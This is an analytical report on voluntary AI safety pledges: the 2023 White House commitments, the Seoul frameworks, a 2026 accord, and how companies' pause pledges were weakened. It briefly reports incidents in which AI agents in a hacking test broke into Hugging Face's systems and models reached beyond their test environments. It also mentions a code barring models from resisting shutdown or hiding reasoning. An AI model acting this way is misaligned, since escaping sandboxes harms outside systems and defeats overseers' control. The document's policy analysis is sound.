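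Whether any of this is informal adherence depends on what the companies were following. A company that obeys a rule for fear of a penalty can still be adhering informally, as South Korea was. But Article 4 was a published rule that specified which conduct would be penalized, and a state could avoid the penalty by meeting the limits. The American framework did not yet exist in June 2026. Officials finished it in August and had still not published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). OpenAI was therefore complying with a request about one model, and perhaps trying to avoid what had happened to Anthropic. Altman described a changed plan, so the request did affect what OpenAI did, but the company was closer to obeying an order than to following a norm.

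Since August, a company that gives early access may be following the framework, but outsiders cannot check because they have not seen the text. Companies may also give access partly out of habit. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a US government institute test their models before release, almost two years before the order. The reasons will be easier to judge if an administration loses interest, because a company that kept offering access would be acting on something other than pressure.

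### When firms keep promises to regulate themselves

Evidence from American factories suggests that threatening sanctions produces weaker follow-through on voluntary commitments. In "Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic" (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep that commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

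Monitoring companies is thus different from threatening them, and the US treatment of AI companies in June 2026 involved more threat than monitoring. SB 53 also involves little monitoring, since the state relies mostly on what companies publish and report. The comparison with factories is loose, because factories faced existing, detailed legal limits on pollution, while frontier developers mostly wrote their own limits. Sites that volunteered without being threatened may also have been better run to begin with, which is the screening problem again.

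### Volunteering to prevent a law

Firms may also follow a voluntary rule to avoid a compulsory one. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett make this argument in "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000). Organising and lobbying for a law is expensive, and if companies voluntarily achieve enough of what the law would, its supporters have too little left to gain to justify the effort.

Suppose a pollution law would be worth 10 to the public and cost 3 to win. The public lobbies and ends up with 7. If companies instead make voluntary cuts worth 8, a law would add only 2, which is less than it would cost to win, so nobody lobbies. Both sides gain, because the public gets 8 instead of 7 and the companies avoid the last and probably most expensive cuts. In support, the three economists found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation, measured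 by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

In this case the companies are following the voluntary rule because of the threat of a law, and their restraint should weaken if that threat fades.

The good result depends on the public knowing what the voluntary cuts are worth. Suppose people believe they are worth 8 when they are worth 2. They still do not lobby, and they end up with 2 when they could have had 7. A weak voluntary rule has displaced a stronger legal one. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which improved its members' reputations more than their pollution, shows how people could make that mistake. So does Tingley and Tomz's finding that a modest climate pledge reduced support for a more ambitious cut. Companies can also volunteer while the pressure is high and stop once it has passed, whereas a law stays in force until it is repealed.

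There are some signs in the United States that voluntary pledges are displacing regulation. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or outside checks. The country stayed with self-regulation in September, when six companies signed an accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But the administration opposed heavy regulation from the start, so the pledges may have given it a convenient argument without changing its policy.

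The voluntary frameworks seem to have helped a law pass in California. In 2024 the legislature approved a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made it easier for the state to sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires companies to write down and follow the kind of policy that most of them had already promised to publish.

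## What signing adds: evidence from AI pledges

On 1 January 2026 California began requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, whether or not they had signed a pledge. Before then, companies that promised to publish one did so without that legal pressure. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 are therefore the best place to look for the effect of signing itself.

### What a signature could change

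A company that signs a pledge can lose reputation for breaking its promise as well as for the conduct itself. In the worked case on reputation, a signer that broke its promise would lose 15 on top of the 12 that any actor would lose for the conduct, and it complied only because of the extra 15. Signing can also settle terms, so that a company and its critics mean the same thing by "outside testing". Some agreements add monitoring, such as inspections or compulsory reports. Some also add a forum where members can question one another's conduct and revise the terms as the technology changes.

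A pledge does little to secure compliance unless its terms are clear. If it is so vague that half of the people who notice the signer's conduct do not consider it a breach, the loss for breaking the promise falls from 15 to 7.5, and the expected loss falls from 13.5 to 9.75. That is less than the 10 the signer loses by complying, so it stops complying.

Yet governments often choose loose terms on purpose. In "Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?" (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson explains that informal agreements are quick to reach, easy to renegotiate, need no ratification, and let governments avoid a conspicuous pledge. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States privately promised to remove its missiles from Turkey, which it could hardly have done in a treaty. But informal promises are also easier to drop, and other governments know this.

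Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), compare agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much power they give outsiders to interpret and enforce them. Agreements that are strong on all three are more credible, but they take longer to negotiate and require governments to give up more independence. Weaker ones suit uncertain subjects, because the parties can learn what works before they commit. Frontier AI is one such subject, since few people in 2023 could have said which tests would matter most in 2026, and a detailed treaty might have required the wrong ones.

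Both articles compare kinds of agreement, so they do not show that signing an informal agreement changes what a company does. If signing has an effect, signers should change more than non-signers after a pledge appears, especially on the parts that require them to give something up.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

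1. have people inside and outside the company probe models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
7. do research on risks to society;
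8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own wording. For each company, they searched for documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

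The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average hides large differences between indicators:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
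| Red-teaming covers all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

A company that wants to sell a model has to describe what it can do, so the companies probably would have met the criterion they all met even without signing. The highest average for any commitment, 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, is also misleading, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and met the promise by having nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment.

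Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% can be right. Eleven companies scored zero, and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

The scores measure disclosure and are weak evidence about conduct in either direction. A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they were doing. This matters most for the security of model weights, since describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the eleven may have had good security that they kept quiet about. A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children through its work with two child-safety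 organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some of the abuse.

The pledge's scope was also unclear. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. On a strict reading, a company that never built such a model had promised almost nothing. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. Wang and colleagues sensibly scored each company's flagship model instead, but a company with a low score could argue that the pledge had never applied to that model.

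#### Early and late signers

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months cannot explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean the gap reflects screening.

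Inflection supports this explanation. It signed in July but scored only 36.7%, much like the September group. It was also the only one of the seven outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded that month and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Forum members averaged 74.4% and everyone else 40.7%, so membership tracks the scores more closely than the date of signing does. (Inflection is an awkward case, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.)

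The forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical guidance on safety frameworks. But it recruits companies that build the most advanced models, and those companies have more to disclose and more people asking them to. Most members also earned a point simply for joining, on the indicator for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. One point is worth 3.3 percentage points, a small part of a gap of almost 34.

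The larger problem is that all sixteen companies had signed the pledge. Without non-signers to compare them with or scores from before July 2023, the study cannot show how much the pledge changed their behavior. The search also covered the first half of 2023, so a company could earn points for things it did before signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signers publish a report within about six months, saying what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would be tempted to make themselves look good, but outsiders would still have claims to check.

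### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a better test because they include a promise that outsiders can check. Each signer agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation group METR, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. That month is a useful cutoff because California's law took effect a few weeks later.

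| Position by December 2025 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published before Seoul, then signed | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Signed, and published after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 9 |
| Signed, but had not published | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | 8 |
| Had neither signed nor published | Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others | – |

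Twelve of the twenty signers, or 60%, had published a framework. Signing cannot explain three of these, because Anthropic published in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the summit. Without these three, nine of seventeen published, or 53%. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, is a doubtful case because it published in July 2024 and was not among the original sixteen signers. Without Magic, the rate is eight of sixteen, or half.

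Timing is the best evidence that the pledge mattered for some of the nine. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, all published in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and xAI released a draft at the same time. Companies working to their own schedules would be unlikely to finish together. They might all have published eventually, and Microsoft and Amazon could follow their competitors' example, but the deadline made them publish sooner.

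The comparison with non-signers is weak evidence that signing led companies to publish frameworks. Meta signed and published, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which build some of the strongest open-weight models, did neither. But the Chinese companies that did sign, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI, had not published either, so signing made no visible difference among these five Chinese companies. American and European governments, journalists and campaigners were asking Western companies for frameworks, and fewer people were asking in China. Location is not the whole explanation, though, because Mistral, the leading French developer, also signed and did not publish.

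DeepSeek and Alibaba both joined a Chinese industry commitment in December 2024 that covers matters such as red-teaming and safety teams. At least one Chinese institution outside the Seoul commitments has also written a framework. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published one with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, partly as a model for other developers. This looks like informal adherence, since the idea of such a document came from the companies and the summits. But the laboratory does not sell models as the others do, so it gives up less by following the norm.

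#### Publishing a framework and keeping the promise

Besides publishing frameworks, the signers promised to use them to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to commit not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below those thresholds. In METR's review, nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds based on what a model can do, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

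Only six had all three: Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of those had published before Seoul. On this stricter count, the signature can explain at most three of the twenty signers' frameworks, where the simple count of publications suggested nine. It is a rough measure, because a company can revise its framework and because METR recorded whether an element was present and not how good it was. (Some companies have since dropped their promises to pause.)

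The frameworks are also weak by the standards of older industries. Researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%.

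Those scores describe what companies wrote, just as Wang and colleagues' scores describe what companies disclosed. A company with a thin document may still be careful, and aviation had decades to develop its methods. But if a framework is too vague for anyone to predict what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold, nobody can say afterwards that the company broke its word. The 54% figure is more informative, because it suggests that companies could promise much more without inventing anything new.

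### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the accord's main author. The idea came from his conversation with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and administration officials helped shape it.

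Companies that write their own terms in a few days are unlikely to choose very demanding ones. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signers were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. Of the accord's four layers (internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee), the internal controls are the most specific. According to Mascellino, these controls should monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, both during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The board committee receives reports from everyone who runs or checks the controls, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

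The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The four layers resemble the way banks have long organised their risk control, and they improve on the 2023 commitments by making particular people responsible for checking whether the rest is happening. But every report in the four layers ends with the company's own board, so an outside auditor who finds a serious failure may be the only outsider who knows of it. The accord also set no penalties and, at first, no dates. The four layers don't include a level of danger at which a company must stop, which the Seoul signers had at least promised to define.

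The people who made the accord disagreed about how much it settled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

#### The December deadlines

The government then gave the accord a forum. In October a White House task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and began a 120-day study of how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also told AI companies to report incidents, Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds. On 3 December the task force met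 the six signers, and the White House announced dates:

| Deadline | What each signer is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to convene independent board members to check compliance |

These dates are the clearest thing signing has added so far. Without them, a company that did nothing for a year could say it was still preparing. From 1 January, anyone can ask a signer who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. In the reputation model, a date raises the chance that others notice a breach and agree that it is one.

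The wording gives the companies considerable leeway. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet, so a missed meeting would not strictly break the commitment. The standards due in January are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, a company has to hire an auditor by a set date, but the auditor has no deadline to finish.

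It is also unclear whether signing led to the dates. The signers were meeting with a government that had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, and the task force's study will end in February, soon after the January deadline. The companies have good reason to show progress before officials decide whether to recommend laws. If the six meet the deadlines, fear of regulation could explain it as well as their promise does. Still, the White House announced dates for the companies that had signed, and its list of those at the meeting did not include Microsoft or Amazon.

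### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon, the two non-signers, do not appear to reject safety norms. Both made the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, and both published frameworks. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 73.3% and Amazon 66.7% for disclosure. Among the accord's signers, Meta also scored 66.7% and Nvidia only 50.0%. Whether a company signed the accord is therefore a poor guide to how much it had disclosed before.

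On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code is similar in spirit to the accord's internal controls, but it cannot be adherence to the accord because Microsoft published it fifteen days earlier. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and meant a revised version to guide development from 2027, according to "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026).

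Seven weeks after the lunch, Microsoft (2026) and a group of other organisations launched an AI Transparency Initiative. It addresses the complaint that organisations using AI often cannot reconstruct what happened after someone gave a model a request. The timing is more likely a coincidence than a result of the accord, because the announcement presents the initiative as a way to strengthen business customers' trust, which Microsoft would want without any accord.

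Microsoft has signed some pledges, including the Dumfries House Principles, another voluntary text, and, on 9 November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Under the Paris Call, companies promise outside testing "where appropriate". Like the September accord, the call has no deadlines, and it sets no common limits on risk. The promise of outside testing overlaps with the accord's outside audit, so Microsoft has now promised some of the same conduct to a different audience.

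Microsoft is a poor test of informal adherence to the accord because, if it hires an outside evaluator next spring, its Paris signature would explain the decision at least as well as the accord would. Amazon has fewer recent moves to interpret. Its framework dates from February 2025, nineteen months before the accord, and METR found that it sets conditions for halting a model's deployment but not its development. An abrupt change at Amazon would be easier to notice, though other rules would still make the cause hard to identify. For example, both companies signed the EU code, which already provides for oversight by a board committee or a similar independent body.

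#### What would count as evidence

A non-signer's conduct would be good evidence of the accord's influence only if nothing else could easily explain it. Having a safety team would not count, because large developers had those long before September. Hiring an outside auditor would be a little better, especially if the auditor judged the company's controls as a whole instead of testing one model before release. Adopting the minimum standards that the six signers settle on in January would be much better, because those standards would not exist without the accord. Internal documents showing that staff at Amazon or Microsoft use the accord's four layers as a checklist would also be much better, though outsiders would probably see those only in a lawsuit or a leak.

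Researchers should also compare changes, not levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company had two of the four layers in September 2026, and that by the following summer the signers have all four and the non-signers three. The signers gained one more layer than the non-signers, so signing seems to have added one. That is right if the non-signers added their third layer because customers had begun to expect it. But if they added it because the accord had changed what everybody expects of a careful company, the accord added two layers for signers and one for non-signers. The figures are the same in both cases, so researchers can tell them apart only by finding out why and when the non-signers changed.

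### Responsible Care as a warning

Signing can also improve a company's image without changing its conduct, as seems to have happened with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The trade association that ran it had no effective penalties, and for years it did not have outsiders check whether members followed its codes.

"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for size and type of production. It found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business and better known.

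The programme therefore attracted companies with poor records, the opposite of what screening would predict. Companies with both a poor record and a public image to protect gained most from membership, and because nobody punished laggards, they could protect that image without meeting the programme's requirements. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher result in "Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (2013), estimating that from 1988 to 2001, plants whose owners had joined raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants whose owners had not.

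Like those chemical companies, the accord's signers had safety problems to answer for. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments, so a pledge to control such behaviour was convenient. The pledge could still be sincere, since a company that has just had an accident may also be the most eager to prevent another. The pollution data let King and Lenox assess results rather than motives.

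The parallel is weaker in other ways, some of which favour the accord. Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association, which companies also joined for lobbying and other services, whereas each of the six signed the accord individually. Rivals and journalists can watch six famous companies more easily than well over a hundred chemical firms. The accord also provides for outside auditors from the start, while the chemical industry made outside certification compulsory only in the 2000s. Pollution was just one of the programme's concerns, so a company might have improved its handling of dangerous chemicals without releasing less of them.

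The accord's most serious disadvantage compared with Responsible Care is the lack of data. Every sizeable chemical plant, member or not, had to report its releases on the same form, so King and Lenox could tell that members were lagging. No comparable record covers AI models that escape their test environments or staff who skip an evaluation. California requires reports of serious incidents, but it counts few events as serious and does not publish each report. If signing the accord had the same effect on AI companies as Responsible Care had on chemical companies, outsiders might have no way of finding out.

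## How informal adherence erodes

Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies, but they can compare successive versions of the companies' published promises. The leading developers rewrote theirs several times between 2023 and 2026. The changes show how a company can move away from a norm while still publishing a safety framework and praising the idea behind the norm.

### Five ways to move away from a norm

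Some companies keep a promise late or only in part. Lateness is easy to notice when the promise has a date. Gallagher points out that xAI first released a draft made up largely of placeholders, then published its full framework six months after the Seoul deadline. Partial compliance is harder to see. According to Anthropic's policy page (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its latest round of safety tests had been three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the missing techniques. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing had made the tests worse.

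A company can also leave the text alone and read it more narrowly. Comparing versions won't reveal this, so outsiders have to compare the text with what the company does. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found no ambiguity. The requirement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not mention long-range independence, but the description of the risk beside it does. OpenAI's reading therefore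 has some basis, though the critics' is more natural.

Adding a condition weakens a promise without removing it. Readers can check for weakened promises by comparing dated versions of a policy and looking for a "will" that has become a "may", or a new sentence that begins with "if". The most important new conditions in AI concern what rivals do.

Companies sometimes delete a promise without drawing attention to it, so the safest way to find deletions is to compare the full texts. Adler noticed that OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 no longer required safety tests on fine-tuned versions of a model (versions given extra training for a particular purpose) unless the company planned to release the model's weights. OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this.

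Open rejection is the easiest form of erosion to detect because the actor announces it, as the five countries that left the landmine treaty did. An actor outside a formal agreement can often stop complying without notice, as either government could with New START's limits once the treaty had expired. An actor that expects a breach to hurt its reputation has reason to prefer forms that are harder to see, or at least harder to call a breach.

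### What the companies promised about stopping

A pause pledge is a company's promise to halt development or release if a model crosses a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. It is the most demanding promise in the safety frameworks, because a company that keeps it could lose its place in the market. The table lists the main changes in wording.

| Date | Company | Promise or change |
|---|---|---|
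| September 2023 | Anthropic | Will pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fall behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Will release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and develop further only those rated "high" or lower |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Would put development or release on hold, or take other protective steps, if safeguards were not ready |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its response "may" include a hold, and its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
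| February 2025 | Meta | Will stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| March 2025 at the latest | Anthropic | Keeps the pause, but may lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Will halt development at "Critical" capability until it has specified safeguards, but may adjust its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the general promise to pause and keeps a promise to delay in two situations |

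#### Anthropic

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that govern laboratory work with dangerous germs. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The company foresaw loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

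Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", the protections against theft that its next level required. But a different footnote now said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote largely reversed the one from 2023, but Anthropic's change log does not mention it under any version. The only change the log lists for version 2.2 concerns theft by insiders, so the footnote probably dates from March 2025 or earlier.

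Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong safeguards for the most dangerous models are now mainly a recommendation to the industry, of which Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix keeps a promise to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The promise applies in two situations:

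- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

The 2025 clause had Anthropic pause by default, with an exception if a rival was careless. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic continues by default and has to delay only if it can show that its rivals are either far behind or careful. If two rivals are close to building such a model, and one publishes excellent evidence of its safeguards while the other publishes nothing, the policy requires no delay because neither condition is met. Anthropic will seldom have to delay, because the leading companies are close together and few of them reveal enough to prove that they are careful. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals are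 far behind or careful.

In April Anthropic added a sentence saying it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It used that freedom in November 2026, when it delayed a training run. A company can therefore weaken a pledge and later do something close to what the pledge required, but nobody could have held Anthropic to the November delay in advance.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, along with the rule against releasing any model rated above medium. OpenAI could now release a model rated "High" if it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next rating, "Critical", the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a stricter standard.

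OpenAI's competitor clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. After rigorously confirming this, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it discloses the change publicly, and it remains more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could also remain more protective with very few of its own. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

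The promise to halt was first tested in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Smaller runs continued under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, four days after the large run had restarted, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale on 3 September, according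 to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Whether this kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified its safeguards, and the company was still defining new requirements throughout August while some of Astra's training continued. On a strict reading, all of that training should have stopped. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the rating. It also attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the pledge may not have caused the pause. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Even so, OpenAI gave up several weeks of work on its most valuable product and did not cite its competitor clause to justify giving up less.

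#### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first framework allowed protective steps other than a pause, so it never promised a pause outright. The 2025 revision weakened even this limited commitment, as the table shows, and made Google's conduct depend on its rivals'. Google reasoned, much as Anthropic later did, that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer adopts them.

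In its framework, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the framework's definition of a threshold, which depends on how far Meta's model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already do the same damage, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable anything. On that reading, the framework included a competitor clause from the start, but did not require Meta to announce when it used the clause.

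METR's December 2025 review found that all four companies still had conditions for halting development, though it did not assess how strong those conditions were. By the following summer, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had concluded that all four had weakened or voided their pledges. The case against Meta is the weakest, because the institute's summary doesn't identify the changes in Meta's wording.

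### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the general pledge is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops and the others continue, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would lose access to the most advanced models, and with it much of its ability to do useful safety research and influence governments. The world could end up less safe than if the company had continued. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made little sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

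The argument holds only if the pause is long enough for the company to lose its position, its rivals are less careful than it is, and they don't slow down in response. A company with a three-month lead would probably lose its position if it stopped for a year, but a delay of a few weeks is probably too short, as OpenAI's experience in August suggests. The argument is therefore a better case for limiting how long a company promises to wait than for promising nothing.

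Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, gave a different reason. He wrote that the old rules put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities. If a test result could stop the company's most important project, the people interpreting it would have a strong motive to find it reassuring. Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The pressure comes partly from what the company stands to lose under the rule and partly from letting it judge its own tests. Giving outside testers the final word would reduce the pressure and leave the rule in place.

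Critics reply that even careless developers can make the argument about careless rivals, since few executives think their own company is the reckless one. If every developer accepts the argument, none will stop. The 2023 footnote had already rejected it. Anthropic also admitted in 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while others raced on, had "not yet arisen" when it gave up the pledge. Gallagher cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not pay for restraint.

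Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy may have damaged confidence in other companies' promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to safety commitments from AI companies. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if the company with the strongest reputation for caution cannot.

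### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The finding about the four companies comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which aims to put reputational pressure on companies by making their safety practices easy to compare. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence from before 4 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's pause in August or Anthropic's delay in November.

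| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
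| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

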